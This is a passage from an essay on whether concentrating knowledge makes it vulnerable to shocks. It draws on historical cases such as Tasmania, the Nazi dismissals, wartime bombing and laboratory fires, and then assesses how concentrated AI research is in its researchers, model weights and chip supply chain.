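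Suppose a war has a 30% chance of destroying any given centre of learning, and each centre holds a full copy of everything known. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all *n* centres is 0.3ⁿ. If there is also a 5% chance of a single event that destroys every centre at once, the total risk becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ.

| Number of centres | Chance of total loss, independent risks only (%) | With a 5% shared risk (%) |
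|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 33.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 5.0 |

With five centres, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared event. Doubling the centres to ten would barely reduce that risk, while halving the chance of the shared event would cut it to 2.7%. Beyond the first few centres, whether one cause can reach them all matters more than how many there are.

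These numbers are invented, but engineers who store data for decades face the same problem. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues warn that designers often assume copies fail independently when they don't. They conclude that adding copies without making them more independent "does not help much". One of their examples is a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its backup across the river took over correctly, but chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and eventually it could not keep running without them.

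Northern Italy had a similar problem in 1630. It had many manufacturing cities, but they could not replace one another's skilled workers because the plague struck them all at the same time.

Survivors also have to replace what a shock destroys. Suppose the five centres face three wars in a row and no shared event. If people restock the ruined centres after each war, the chance of losing everything is about 0.7%. If nobody does, the chance rises to about 12%, because the losses accumulate.

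This assumes that the centres duplicate one another. If each of the five holds a skill that the others lack, and research needs all five skills, the chance of losing at least one skill is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). A single centre that held all five would have a 30% chance of failing. Spreading knowledge out can therefore make research easier to interrupt, even though it makes losing all the knowledge much less likely.

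### Skills that people cannot write down

Copying a book doesn't always copy the knowledge behind it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied this problem in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, using the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections. They distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on through practice and personal contact. According to the definitions quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, people can store and copy explicit knowledge by impersonal means such as documents and computer files, while tacit knowledge hasn't been written down and perhaps can't be.

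Some of the two sociologists' best evidence comes from attempts to copy the first American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, the sociologists report that Soviet physicists set out simply to copy that design. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

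Missing skills were not the only cause of these delays. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The British case is also ambiguous, because scientists who had worked on the original bomb should have brought some of its tacit knowledge home. In neither case can we separate the effect of missing skills from that of missing factories and materials.

The interviews with designers are more direct evidence. By the 1990s American weapons laboratories had design programs of up to a million lines of code, but the designers insisted that these did not replace human judgement. The United States then had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if such people died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", because building them again would be more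 like reinventing them than following instructions.

That would be a serious loss but not a permanent one, since the Soviet Union and Britain eventually succeeded. The Southern Song court never managed to rebuild Su Song's clock, even with his book. Stalin gave the bomb top priority, and presumably no Song emperor gave the clock as much. How long it takes to recover a lost skill probably depends heavily on the resources someone is willing to commit to it.

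### How many learners a skill needs

A skill can also fade while plenty of people still practise it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model of how this could happen. In each generation, *N* people learn a skill by imitating whoever is best at it. Most of them do worse than the person they copy, and the most likely result falls short by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. Results also vary, with a spread of β, so a few learners surpass their teacher through luck or experiment. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

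−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The logarithm is there because the best of *N* learners is, on average, β ln *N* better than the average learner. A larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional for the next generation to copy. The 0.577 is there because the results are lopsided, with a few very good copies pulling the average above the most likely outcome.

Skill holds steady when the number of learners, *N*, equals exp(α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α/β = 7, that number is about 616. A fall from 2,000 learners to 1,000 slows improvement from 1.18β to 0.48β per generation, and a further fall to 500 makes the skill decline by 0.21β per generation. A harder skill, with α/β = 9, needs about 4,550 learners to hold steady. The same loss of people can therefore make a difficult skill decline while a simpler one keeps improving.

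The length of the shortage also matters. Two generations with 500 learners would lower the skill with α/β = 7 by a total of 0.42β, and one generation with 1,000 learners would more than reverse that loss. In this model, a brief shock does little harm to a widely practised skill as long as the number of learners recovers.

Henrich's example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. After allowing for children, older people and the division of work between men and women, Henrich puts *N* at 800 to 1,000. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, and Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

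The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians once had more tools and skills. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, shortly after fish bones do. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits the prediction that simpler skills survive.

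Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because neither was worth the effort in their climate. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar environment further from the equator and had fishing nets, barbed spears, bows and sewn capes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

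### Henrich's critics

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and the Tasmanian example. They say the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making is the bone point, which takes little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make and should have disappeared first if isolation had destroyed the most difficult skills. This is a strong objection, although the two sides disagree about how good the canoes were. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming.

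Vaesen and colleagues also argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best person available. If everyone learned only from their parents, population size would have no effect on skill. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answer that occasionally copying the best person is enough for population size to matter. If learners do so a fraction *p* of the time, skill changes *p* times as fast as if they always did, but the critical population size stays the same. They also cite studies in which people first learn from their parents, then update what they learned when they see someone doing better. Henrich and colleagues seem to be right on this point.

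The evidence from real societies is less favourable to them. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two linked larger populations to more complex culture. The link looks stronger among farmers. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, environmental risk, such as the danger of food running out, predicts toolkits better than population density does.

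Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies rely on census counts, not on the number of people who share information, which is what matters. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger and better-connected groups built up more skill. Their objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test on past societies, because few records show who learned from whom.

The mechanism is plausible, but it gives the third premise little support. Tasmania's bone tools took thousands of years to disappear, and the people who made them had no books to preserve the skill. Henrich's model fits slow damage, such as the shortage of grammar-school teachers in England after the Black Death, better than it fits the sack of a city.

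### What concentration is good for

Concentration also helps people produce knowledge. In *The Academic Market and the Rise of Universities*, de la Croix, Docquier and colleagues used records of about 48,000 European scholars between 1000 and 1800 to estimate how scholars chose among roughly 100 possible places to work. They measured a university's standing by the prominence of its five best recent scholars. Scholars in general preferred universities that were prestigious and close to their birthplace. The most prominent scholars cared more about prestige and less about distance, so they tended to end up together.

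The economists then used these estimates to simulate what the universities would have produced if scholars had moved differently. In the simulation, gathering the best scholars together raised total output substantially when there were few universities, but had a negligible effect once there were many. The economists acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to establish over such a long period, and the simulation relies on modern library catalogues to judge medieval scholars.

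Concentrating scholars could be worth a good deal of risk even if the benefit were modest. If gathering them in one city raised their output by a tenth, the city would gain ten years' worth of work in a century. Dispersing them would have been better only if a shock caused a greater loss. An era that ended because its scholars were concentrated might never have been remarkable if they had been dispersed.

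Dividing knowledge among specialists involves a similar trade-off. In *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023) simulated populations that invent tools and sometimes forget them, more easily as the number of tools grows. A population of 1,000 levels off at about 2,900 tools when everyone learns the same skills, but reaches 4,285 when it splits into four specialised groups.

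Each tool then depends on fewer people, and small groups lose tools more easily. In the model, the number of tools in a group of 1,000 varied by only 6.7% between its highest and lowest points, compared with 22.5% in a group of 100. A group of ten at some point lost all its tools. The true risk is probably smaller, because real specialists share some knowledge with outsiders, which the model leaves out.

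Several centres in regular contact might offer much of the benefit of concentration with less of the danger. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models populations that develop separately, after which migrants combine their ideas to produce inventions that neither population had. Medieval universities worked somewhat like this. Their scholars all used Latin, and from the end of the thirteenth century the Church let universities grant degrees whose holders could teach anywhere in Europe.

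### The episodes compared

The table below compares the main episodes. The concentration ratings are rough judgements, because nobody has counted centres or copies consistently across all the episodes.

| Episode | What the shock hit | How concentrated it was | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli's library | Books | Very high: one collection | One known leaf survives |
| Kaifeng, 1127 | The court, its instruments and skilled staff | High for clockmaking, low for most techniques | Invention moved south, but nobody there could rebuild the clock |
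| Northern China, 1211–1234 | People | Low | Enormous population loss, but later advances in astronomy and algebra |
| Baghdad, 1258 | People, the caliph's court and some books | High for scholars, lower for texts | Scholarship resumed and astronomy moved elsewhere |
| Southern China, 1276–1279 | The dynasty, and people in some regions | Low | Farming kept improving, and algebra faded later |
| Western Europe, 1347–1352 | People | Low: 25 to 30 universities | The oldest universities survived, but English schooling probably got worse |
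| Egypt, after 1347 | People who maintained the canals | Low for people, but farms shared the same canals | Harvests and wages fell |
| Northern Italy, 1629–1631 | People, including skilled workers | Low: many cities | Lasting urban decline, while science was already losing its lead |

The third premise fits the cases of single crafts and collections well. Tripoli's books and Su Song's clock are the clearest losses in the table, and in both cases the knowledge was held in one place or by very few people.

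Concentration doesn't explain the end of whole eras well. Baghdad had an unusual concentration of scholars, but its large libraries reopened within two years of the city's conquest. The most lasting economic damage came in northern Italy and Egypt, where workers were spread over a wide area and plague reached nearly all of it. Knowledge is in most danger when one shock can reach most of the people who have it, whether they live in one city or in fifty.

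### Eras that survived a shock

The episodes in the table were not chosen at random. They are famous, several of them because people already blame them for ending a golden age. Suppose that 20 innovative eras each suffered an invasion or an epidemic, and that four of them ended soon afterwards. A historian who looked only at those four would find a shock every time and might conclude that shocks usually end innovative eras, even though the other 16 survived. To tell whether the shocks mattered, the historian would also need to know how many similar eras ended over the same period without one. If that was also one in five, the shocks made no difference.

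Norberg's list of seven golden ages gives each era one ending, which leaves out the earlier shocks that some of them survived. The list includes Renaissance Italy, but Florence led the early Renaissance after losing more than half its people to the Black Death. It also includes Song China, which survived the loss of its capital and the whole of the north in 1127.

Some of the supposed endings are also doubtful. De la Croix and colleagues write in a footnote that the Mongol invasion destroyed a "University of Baghdad" in 1258, but scholars worked in both of the city's best-known madrasas under Mongol rule.

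The surviving records may also be biased in the other direction, making recovery look more common than it was, because a city that lost all its scholars and books would leave little evidence of what they had known. Merv, which the Mongols sacked in 1221, could be an example.

The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) devastated much of central Europe but rarely appears in accounts of how golden ages ended, which makes it a useful comparison. Curtis and colleagues describe severe disruption to universities, with Calvinist ones among the hardest hit. Heidelberg stayed closed from 1622 to 1652, despite several attempts to reopen it. Many students and scholars fled to neighbouring regions. Enrolment rose at some Lutheran and Catholic universities, probably because they were in safer places or had the right religion.

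Academic human capital per university fell at first in Protestant Germany, Catholic Germany and the borderlands between Germany and France. Around the middle of the war, Catholic Germany and the borderlands began to stagnate, and they did so for a long time. Protestant Germany recovered strongly and eventually had the highest level in Europe. The measure averages only universities that were open, so it understates the damage from Heidelberg's closure, but that can't explain why Protestant Germany overtook the rest of Europe.

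Having many universities probably helped Protestant Germany, because students who couldn't go to Heidelberg had alternatives. But Catholic Germany also had several universities, and it did not recover. Curtis and colleagues describe its universities as heavily dependent on the Jesuits and more concerned with controlling doctrine. This may have mattered more than how many universities there were. England led Europe for a time with only a few.

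## What happens when research loses people, laboratories or contact

The Thirty Years' War scattered scholars, closed universities and devastated the regions around them, so it is hard to say which did the most harm. Economists have studied several modern cases in which scientists lost mainly one thing: colleagues, laboratories or contact with foreign research. From publication records, they can estimate how much each loss harmed research and for how long.

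### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university posts. By 1940 it had removed 15% of the physicists, 14% of the chemists and 19% of the mathematicians at German and Austrian universities. Many were outstanding. The dismissed physicists' papers received 64% of all citations to physics work from the five years before 1933. Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings during the Second World War.

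*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these two events to compare the loss of people with the loss of buildings. An earlier version (2012) describes the data, which cover 105 science departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. Waldinger counted each department's papers in leading journals and expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much departments typically differ from one another.

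| | Dismissals | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run effect of a 10% loss (standard deviations) | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| When output recovered | Not by 1980 | By 1961 |
| Estimated papers lost by affected departments | 9,576 | 1,028 |
| Share of their output lost (%) | 33.5 | 5.7 |

The Allies never listed universities as targets and could not have aimed at a particular department, so bombs are unlikely to have fallen mostly on departments that were already getting worse, which would have made the comparison unfair. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers came within five miles of their destination, and one raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart also hit 25 other cities. Accuracy improved later, but British crews still aimed at whole city centres. At Dresden's technical university, bombing destroyed all of the physics facilities but only 5% of those for chemistry. Waldinger's results also change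 little when he allows for damage to the rest of the city or for local arms industries.

The bombing estimate may still be too low. Damage records were imprecise, and when Waldinger used a second set of records to correct for this, the estimated effect of losing 10% of buildings rose to 0.13 standard deviations in 1950 and 0.11 in 1961. The effect had disappeared by 1970. So the finding that losing people did more lasting harm is more reliable than the finding that it did four times as much harm at first.

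The dismissals caused lasting losses, even though the remaining scientists published about as much as before, even after losing outstanding colleagues. Affected departments were smaller until 1970, and their output was still low in 1980, when their size had recovered.

Much of the lasting damage came from weaker hiring. Each dismissal lowered the average quality of a department's later recruits by 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations, and this effect also lasted until 1980. Good scientists tend to attract others. At Göttingen, the mathematician David Hilbert had helped to bring in the physicist Max Born, who used his influence to hire another physicist, James Franck. The university lost both physicists in 1933. Affected departments also produced weaker doctoral students, and German universities often hired their own graduates. The loss of scientists therefore made the next generation harder to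 train, as the shortage of grammar-school teachers had after the Black Death.

The most eminent scientists were especially hard to replace. Losing one from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for losing any one scientist.

### Equipment that scientists build themselves

Waldinger warns that physical damage might last longer in fields that now depend on expensive machines such as particle accelerators. Laboratories in the 1940s were cheap by comparison. The University of Cologne claimed about $300,000 in 2011 prices for damage to its whole chemical institute, according to a Progress Forum essay also called *Bombs, Brains, and Science*.

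*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines 102 fires, floods, attacks and other incidents that damaged research laboratories between 1980 and 2012, excluding any that killed or injured scientists. It matches 244 heads of damaged laboratories with scientists elsewhere who had similar careers and publication records. After the incidents, the affected scientists published about 16% fewer papers a year than their matches, and the gap had not closed after 20 years. Scientists in the same departments whose own laboratories escaped damage showed no significant decline.

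The effect depended on the kind of equipment scientists lost. Baruffaldi and Gaessler call equipment generic if a laboratory can buy it, even from only a few suppliers. Specialised equipment is what scientists have made or collected for their own research, such as instruments, genetically altered animals and specimens. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost specialised equipment had a lasting fall of about 24% in output, weighted by journal standing. Those who lost only generic equipment had an average fall of about 6%, which was not statistically significant, and most of the harm came in the first two years.

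The economists explain this with a model of how scientists divide their time. In simplified form, a scientist's output is

(1 − *i*) × *A* × *K*ᵝ

where *i* is the share of time spent building equipment, *A* is how productive the research topic still is, *K* is the stock of specialised equipment and β is how much the work depends on it. If β were 0.5, losing three-quarters of the equipment would halve output. Rebuilding it would take time away from research, while the topic became less productive and the rest of the laboratory aged. The scientist might therefore never catch up.

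Losing specialised equipment lowered output by about 33% in newer laboratories but only about 16% in older ones, whose heads were also more likely to move to new topics. A scientist whose topic was nearly exhausted could do better by switching. In the oldest third of laboratories, scientists who lost only equipment that many suppliers sold became more productive afterwards, probably because insurance or their universities paid for newer models.

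These comparisons between kinds of equipment are less certain than the overall result, because specialised equipment was not randomly distributed among scientists, and most who lost it also lost generic equipment. Baruffaldi and Gaessler report similar patterns after controlling for the amount of damage, the field and the scientist's seniority, but scientists who build their own instruments may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

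The study narrows Waldinger's conclusion but doesn't contradict it, because Waldinger followed departments while Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individuals. Departments could renovate, reassign buildings and hire new people, so a department can recover even if some of its scientists never do. Buildings and standard equipment seem fairly easy to replace, but equipment that took years to develop can be as hard to replace as a person.

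### Losing contact with foreign research

Scientists can also lose access to other people's results while keeping their colleagues and laboratories. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies this using the First World War, which split most of the scientific world into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

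Scientific communication between the enemy camps broke down during the First World War. Library stamps at Harvard show that a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication before the war, but took about 500 days in 1917 and still took nearly 150 in 1919. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home.

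It is more likely that scientists had not seen new enemy research than that they knew about it and refused to cite it. If they had refused, they should also have stopped citing enemy papers from before the war, but they kept citing them.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing scientists who had relied heavily on the enemy camp's best research with scientists who had relied on research from home. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the Central camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the estimates imply that biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to biologists. Italian physicists had depended on the enemy camp even more, and their output fell by an estimated 55% relative to scientists who had relied only on leading research from home.

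The war disrupted science in other ways too, but the results hold when the economists leave out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they account for each country's war deaths. Scientists who depended on foreign research were no more likely to die than others. The most productive scientists lost the most output in absolute terms. Losing access to the top 1% of papers did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3%.

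Scientists who had relied on the enemy camp had still not regained their relative position by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. The study doesn't establish why. They may have missed too much to catch up quickly, or lost the personal contacts that helped them follow foreign work. The comparison measures only how much more they lost than other scientists, not the total loss to world science.

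### When leading scientists die

The deaths of leading scientists are another test of how far research depends on a few people. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared these scientists' co-authors with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died. The dead scientists' co-authors published 5 to 8% less afterwards, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted.

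The fall was steeper for co-authors who worked on closely related topics, but not for those whose collaborator had been well connected to the main government agency that funds medical research. This suggests that the co-authors missed the dead scientist's ideas more than any help with funding. People in the same department often work on different problems, which may explain why German scientists who lost eminent colleagues in 1933 remained productive.

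When an eminent scientist dies, the field as a whole can respond differently from the scientist's collaborators. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the narrow fields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before they died. They used a program that groups papers by subject, so they could also follow people who had never worked with the dead scientist. After the deaths, former collaborators published less in these fields, but outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

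Before the scientists died, outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent, not because the scientists controlled grants or journals. After a death, fewer outsiders entered the field if the scientist's close collaborators still controlled funding or publication, or if the field had settled on a narrow set of techniques. The loss of a leader can therefore damage a group of collaborators and still open the field to good new work.

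Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against extending their findings about the life sciences to subjects such as particle physics, where a few very large teams share extremely expensive equipment. Most life scientists work in small, fairly independent fields with modest laboratories.

### A department's loss and the world's

Most of the scientists the Nazis dismissed emigrated, mainly to the United States, Britain, Turkey, Palestine and Switzerland, and most of them found posts at foreign universities. Some of the émigrés set up a relief organisation, which published a list of about 1,650 displaced scholars to help them find work. Of the small minority who stayed, most died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

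The dismissed physicists, chemists and mathematicians published 1,181 papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980. These papers averaged about 27 citations, compared with about 20 for the papers that Waldinger estimates their old departments lost. Many émigrés evidently kept doing excellent work. These totals do not show whether they published less than they would have at home, and they may miss some work abroad because the journal list for the early years leans heavily towards German publications.

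Waldinger compared departments that lost scientists with departments that did not, so subtracting 1,181 from 9,576 does not give the world's loss. If a talented young physicist avoided a damaged department and joined an undamaged one, the second department gained what the first lost. Others may have gone abroad. The world's loss was therefore probably much smaller than the sum of the departments' losses, but nobody can calculate it from these figures.

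The émigrés also influenced the scientists around them, which a count of their own papers leaves out. Iaria and colleagues cite research by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger as evidence that leading scientists draw others into promising fields. For science as a whole, the dismissals moved research more than they ended it. The Progress Forum essay calls the outcome "seemingly zero-sum", since Princeton became a new centre of mathematics as Göttingen declined, but this leaves out the scientists who died and the years of work that others lost.

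### Scarce people and specialised machines

AI research depends on both scarce people and specialised machines. Waldinger's results suggest that an organisation that lost its best researchers could struggle for decades to hire equally good ones, though the field might suffer much less if those researchers found work elsewhere. His results for buildings offer limited reassurance, because recovery by 1961 could mean a delay of up to 16 years after the war. Although that is short in the history of a civilisation, it is very long for a field whose methods change every year.

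Baruffaldi and Gaessler's results suggest that a laboratory suffers only a brief setback when it loses machines it can buy again. Advanced AI chips would count as generic equipment by their definition, even though very few companies can make them. But the scientists in their study could usually order replacements from suppliers that the fire or flood had not damaged. If a shock destroyed the chip suppliers' factories, AI researchers would be more like the scientists who lost equipment they had spent years developing.

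If the results of Iaria and colleagues still apply, a political split would do the most harm to researchers who relied on the other side's best work. Papers no longer travel by ship, so governments or companies would probably have to restrict access to cause a similar break. Research might not recover quickly after the restrictions ended.

The studies of dead scientists suggest newcomers could replace some of the lost leaders and might even improve the field. This is less likely where newcomers can't get the machines they need. If a few organisations owned most of the equipment, they could keep outsiders from entering the field long after their own best researchers had gone.

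There is little evidence on how losing people and machines together affects a field. Waldinger found that German departments that suffered both dismissals and bombing did slightly worse in 1950 than expected from the separate effects. Losing one scientist and 10% of the buildings lowered performance by an extra 0.03 standard deviations, and this extra loss later disappeared. The combined effect could be much larger in a field with scarcer machines, especially if the same shock also hit the places that would normally supply replacements or hire the displaced researchers.

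## Where AI research is concentrated

The fourth premise of the argument from history is that AI research is concentrated in the same sense that knowledge was in earlier eras. Concentration can put existing knowledge at risk, as it did at Tripoli, or only the pace of new work. For AI, the risk to the pace of new work looks much larger than the risk to existing knowledge, although chipmaking is an important exception.

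### Researchers

Much of the leading AI research happens around San Francisco. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists its main offices in the city in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also has its headquarters there, and Google and Meta are about an hour's drive away. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the leading Chinese developers are mostly in Beijing and Hangzhou. OpenAI's British arm had an average of only 110 staff in 2025, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*.

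Researchers are harder to count than employees. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), but that includes lawyers, sales staff and others who don't do research. If a quarter of them were researchers, which is only a guess, there would be about 1,300. At OpenAI, research jobs fell from 23% of hiring in 2021 to 4.4% in 2024, according to *全网吹爆Noam加盟，但OpenAI的亏损账单又厚了一页* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体).

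A few AI researchers are very valuable. Noam Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He left Google in 2021, and in 2024 Google brought him back through a licensing deal worth $2.7 billion. Less than two years later he moved to OpenAI. His career suggests that such people are scarce, but also that unwritten skills spread from one company to another.

Losing one laboratory would probably not set the field back far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on a single capability scale. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another and came from at least three companies. The leading models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so that gap is equivalent to four to five months of progress. The lost laboratory could take much longer to recover, as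 the German departments did after 1933. If many laboratories lost their researchers at once, training replacements from scratch would take about as long as a doctorate.

### AI systems that do research

AI systems now do a good deal of the work of AI research. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

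The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

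The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering, and no one credited AI assistants then. Anthropic might have sped up later by adopting the same technique about a year after OpenAI. METR agrees that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, so the dispute is mainly about 2026. Outsiders can't easily settle it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

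If METR is right, researchers have become much more productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be multiplying their labour roughly tenfold to double the overall pace of research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calls the figure very uncertain.

An AI laboratory that lost half its staff in a shock could give more of their work to AI agents, at least where the work doesn't depend on human judgement. But the agents run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments, so a laboratory that lost its chips would also lose much of its labour. A German physics department in 1944 didn't rely on its equipment for labour in this way.

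### Published methods and model weights

The basic methods of modern AI are described in public papers, with copies all over the world. Recent methods would be easier to lose. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. Methods that valuable may be known only to one company's staff and recorded only in its files. But rivals often reach similar results independently, so if those files were lost, the capability might not be lost for long.

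Model weights are much easier to protect than scholars or manuscripts were. A company that serves customers from several data centres has to keep a copy in each. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, so no single event could plausibly destroy every copy.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models* reports longer lags for some skills: six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a cyber lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

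The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably better evidence, because developers can tune their models to public tests. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

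If every closed model disappeared tomorrow, the world would therefore lose less than a year of progress on the skills these benchmarks measure. Catching up might take longer than the lag implies, because some developers train their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation) and would no longer have stronger models to use. A four-month lag also represents more lost capability when progress is faster.

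Even a model with no surviving copy could be trained again from its code and data. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more.

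Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 100,000 of them could repeat a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, while 10,000 would need most of a year.

### Chips, machines and data centres

Equipment is far more concentrated than people or records. Making an advanced AI chip requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and a factory that can use them. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. The shares below are approximate, and the data-centre figures date from 2025.

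| Equipment | Who supplies or holds it | What a replacement would take |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip designs | Nvidia has most of the market; Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design chips | Moving software to another design, if enough of those chips exist |
| Advanced chip manufacturing | TSMC, about 90%, mostly in Taiwan | Three to four years for a new plant |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands, effectively 100% of sales | ASML took about two decades to develop them |
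| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, nearly 100% | Probably several years for new plants |
| AI data centres | United States about 75% of computing performance, China about 15% | Months at best, if chips and power are available |

The data-centre shares come from a survey of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, which covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's capacity. These shares could be quite inaccurate, but the United States' large lead is not in doubt. In one of the fastest builds, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis in about four months in 2024.

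Chip plants take years to build. TSMC began building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. It could draw on its existing suppliers, and it trained many of the new plant's engineers in Taiwan. A company trying to replace TSMC after a disaster would have neither advantage. Chipmaking is the part of AI where concentration threatens knowledge as well as the pace of research, because much of the skill is tacit and the people who have it work for very few companies.

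These suppliers also can't replace one another, because a chip needs lithography, manufacturing and memory. Losing any one of them would eventually interrupt the work, as in the earlier example of five centres with different skills.

How soon a failure would affect research depends on where it happened. If ASML stopped work, chipmakers could keep using their existing machines for as long as they could maintain them. If TSMC stopped, the supply of new chips would run out within months, but the chips already in data centres would keep working for years. Only damage to the data centres or their power supply would halt research immediately.

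China offers a partial substitute. Export controls keep its chipmakers from buying EUV machines, so they make less capable AI chips with older equipment. Its developers have still produced most of the best open-weight models, using both domestic and foreign chips.

### Funders

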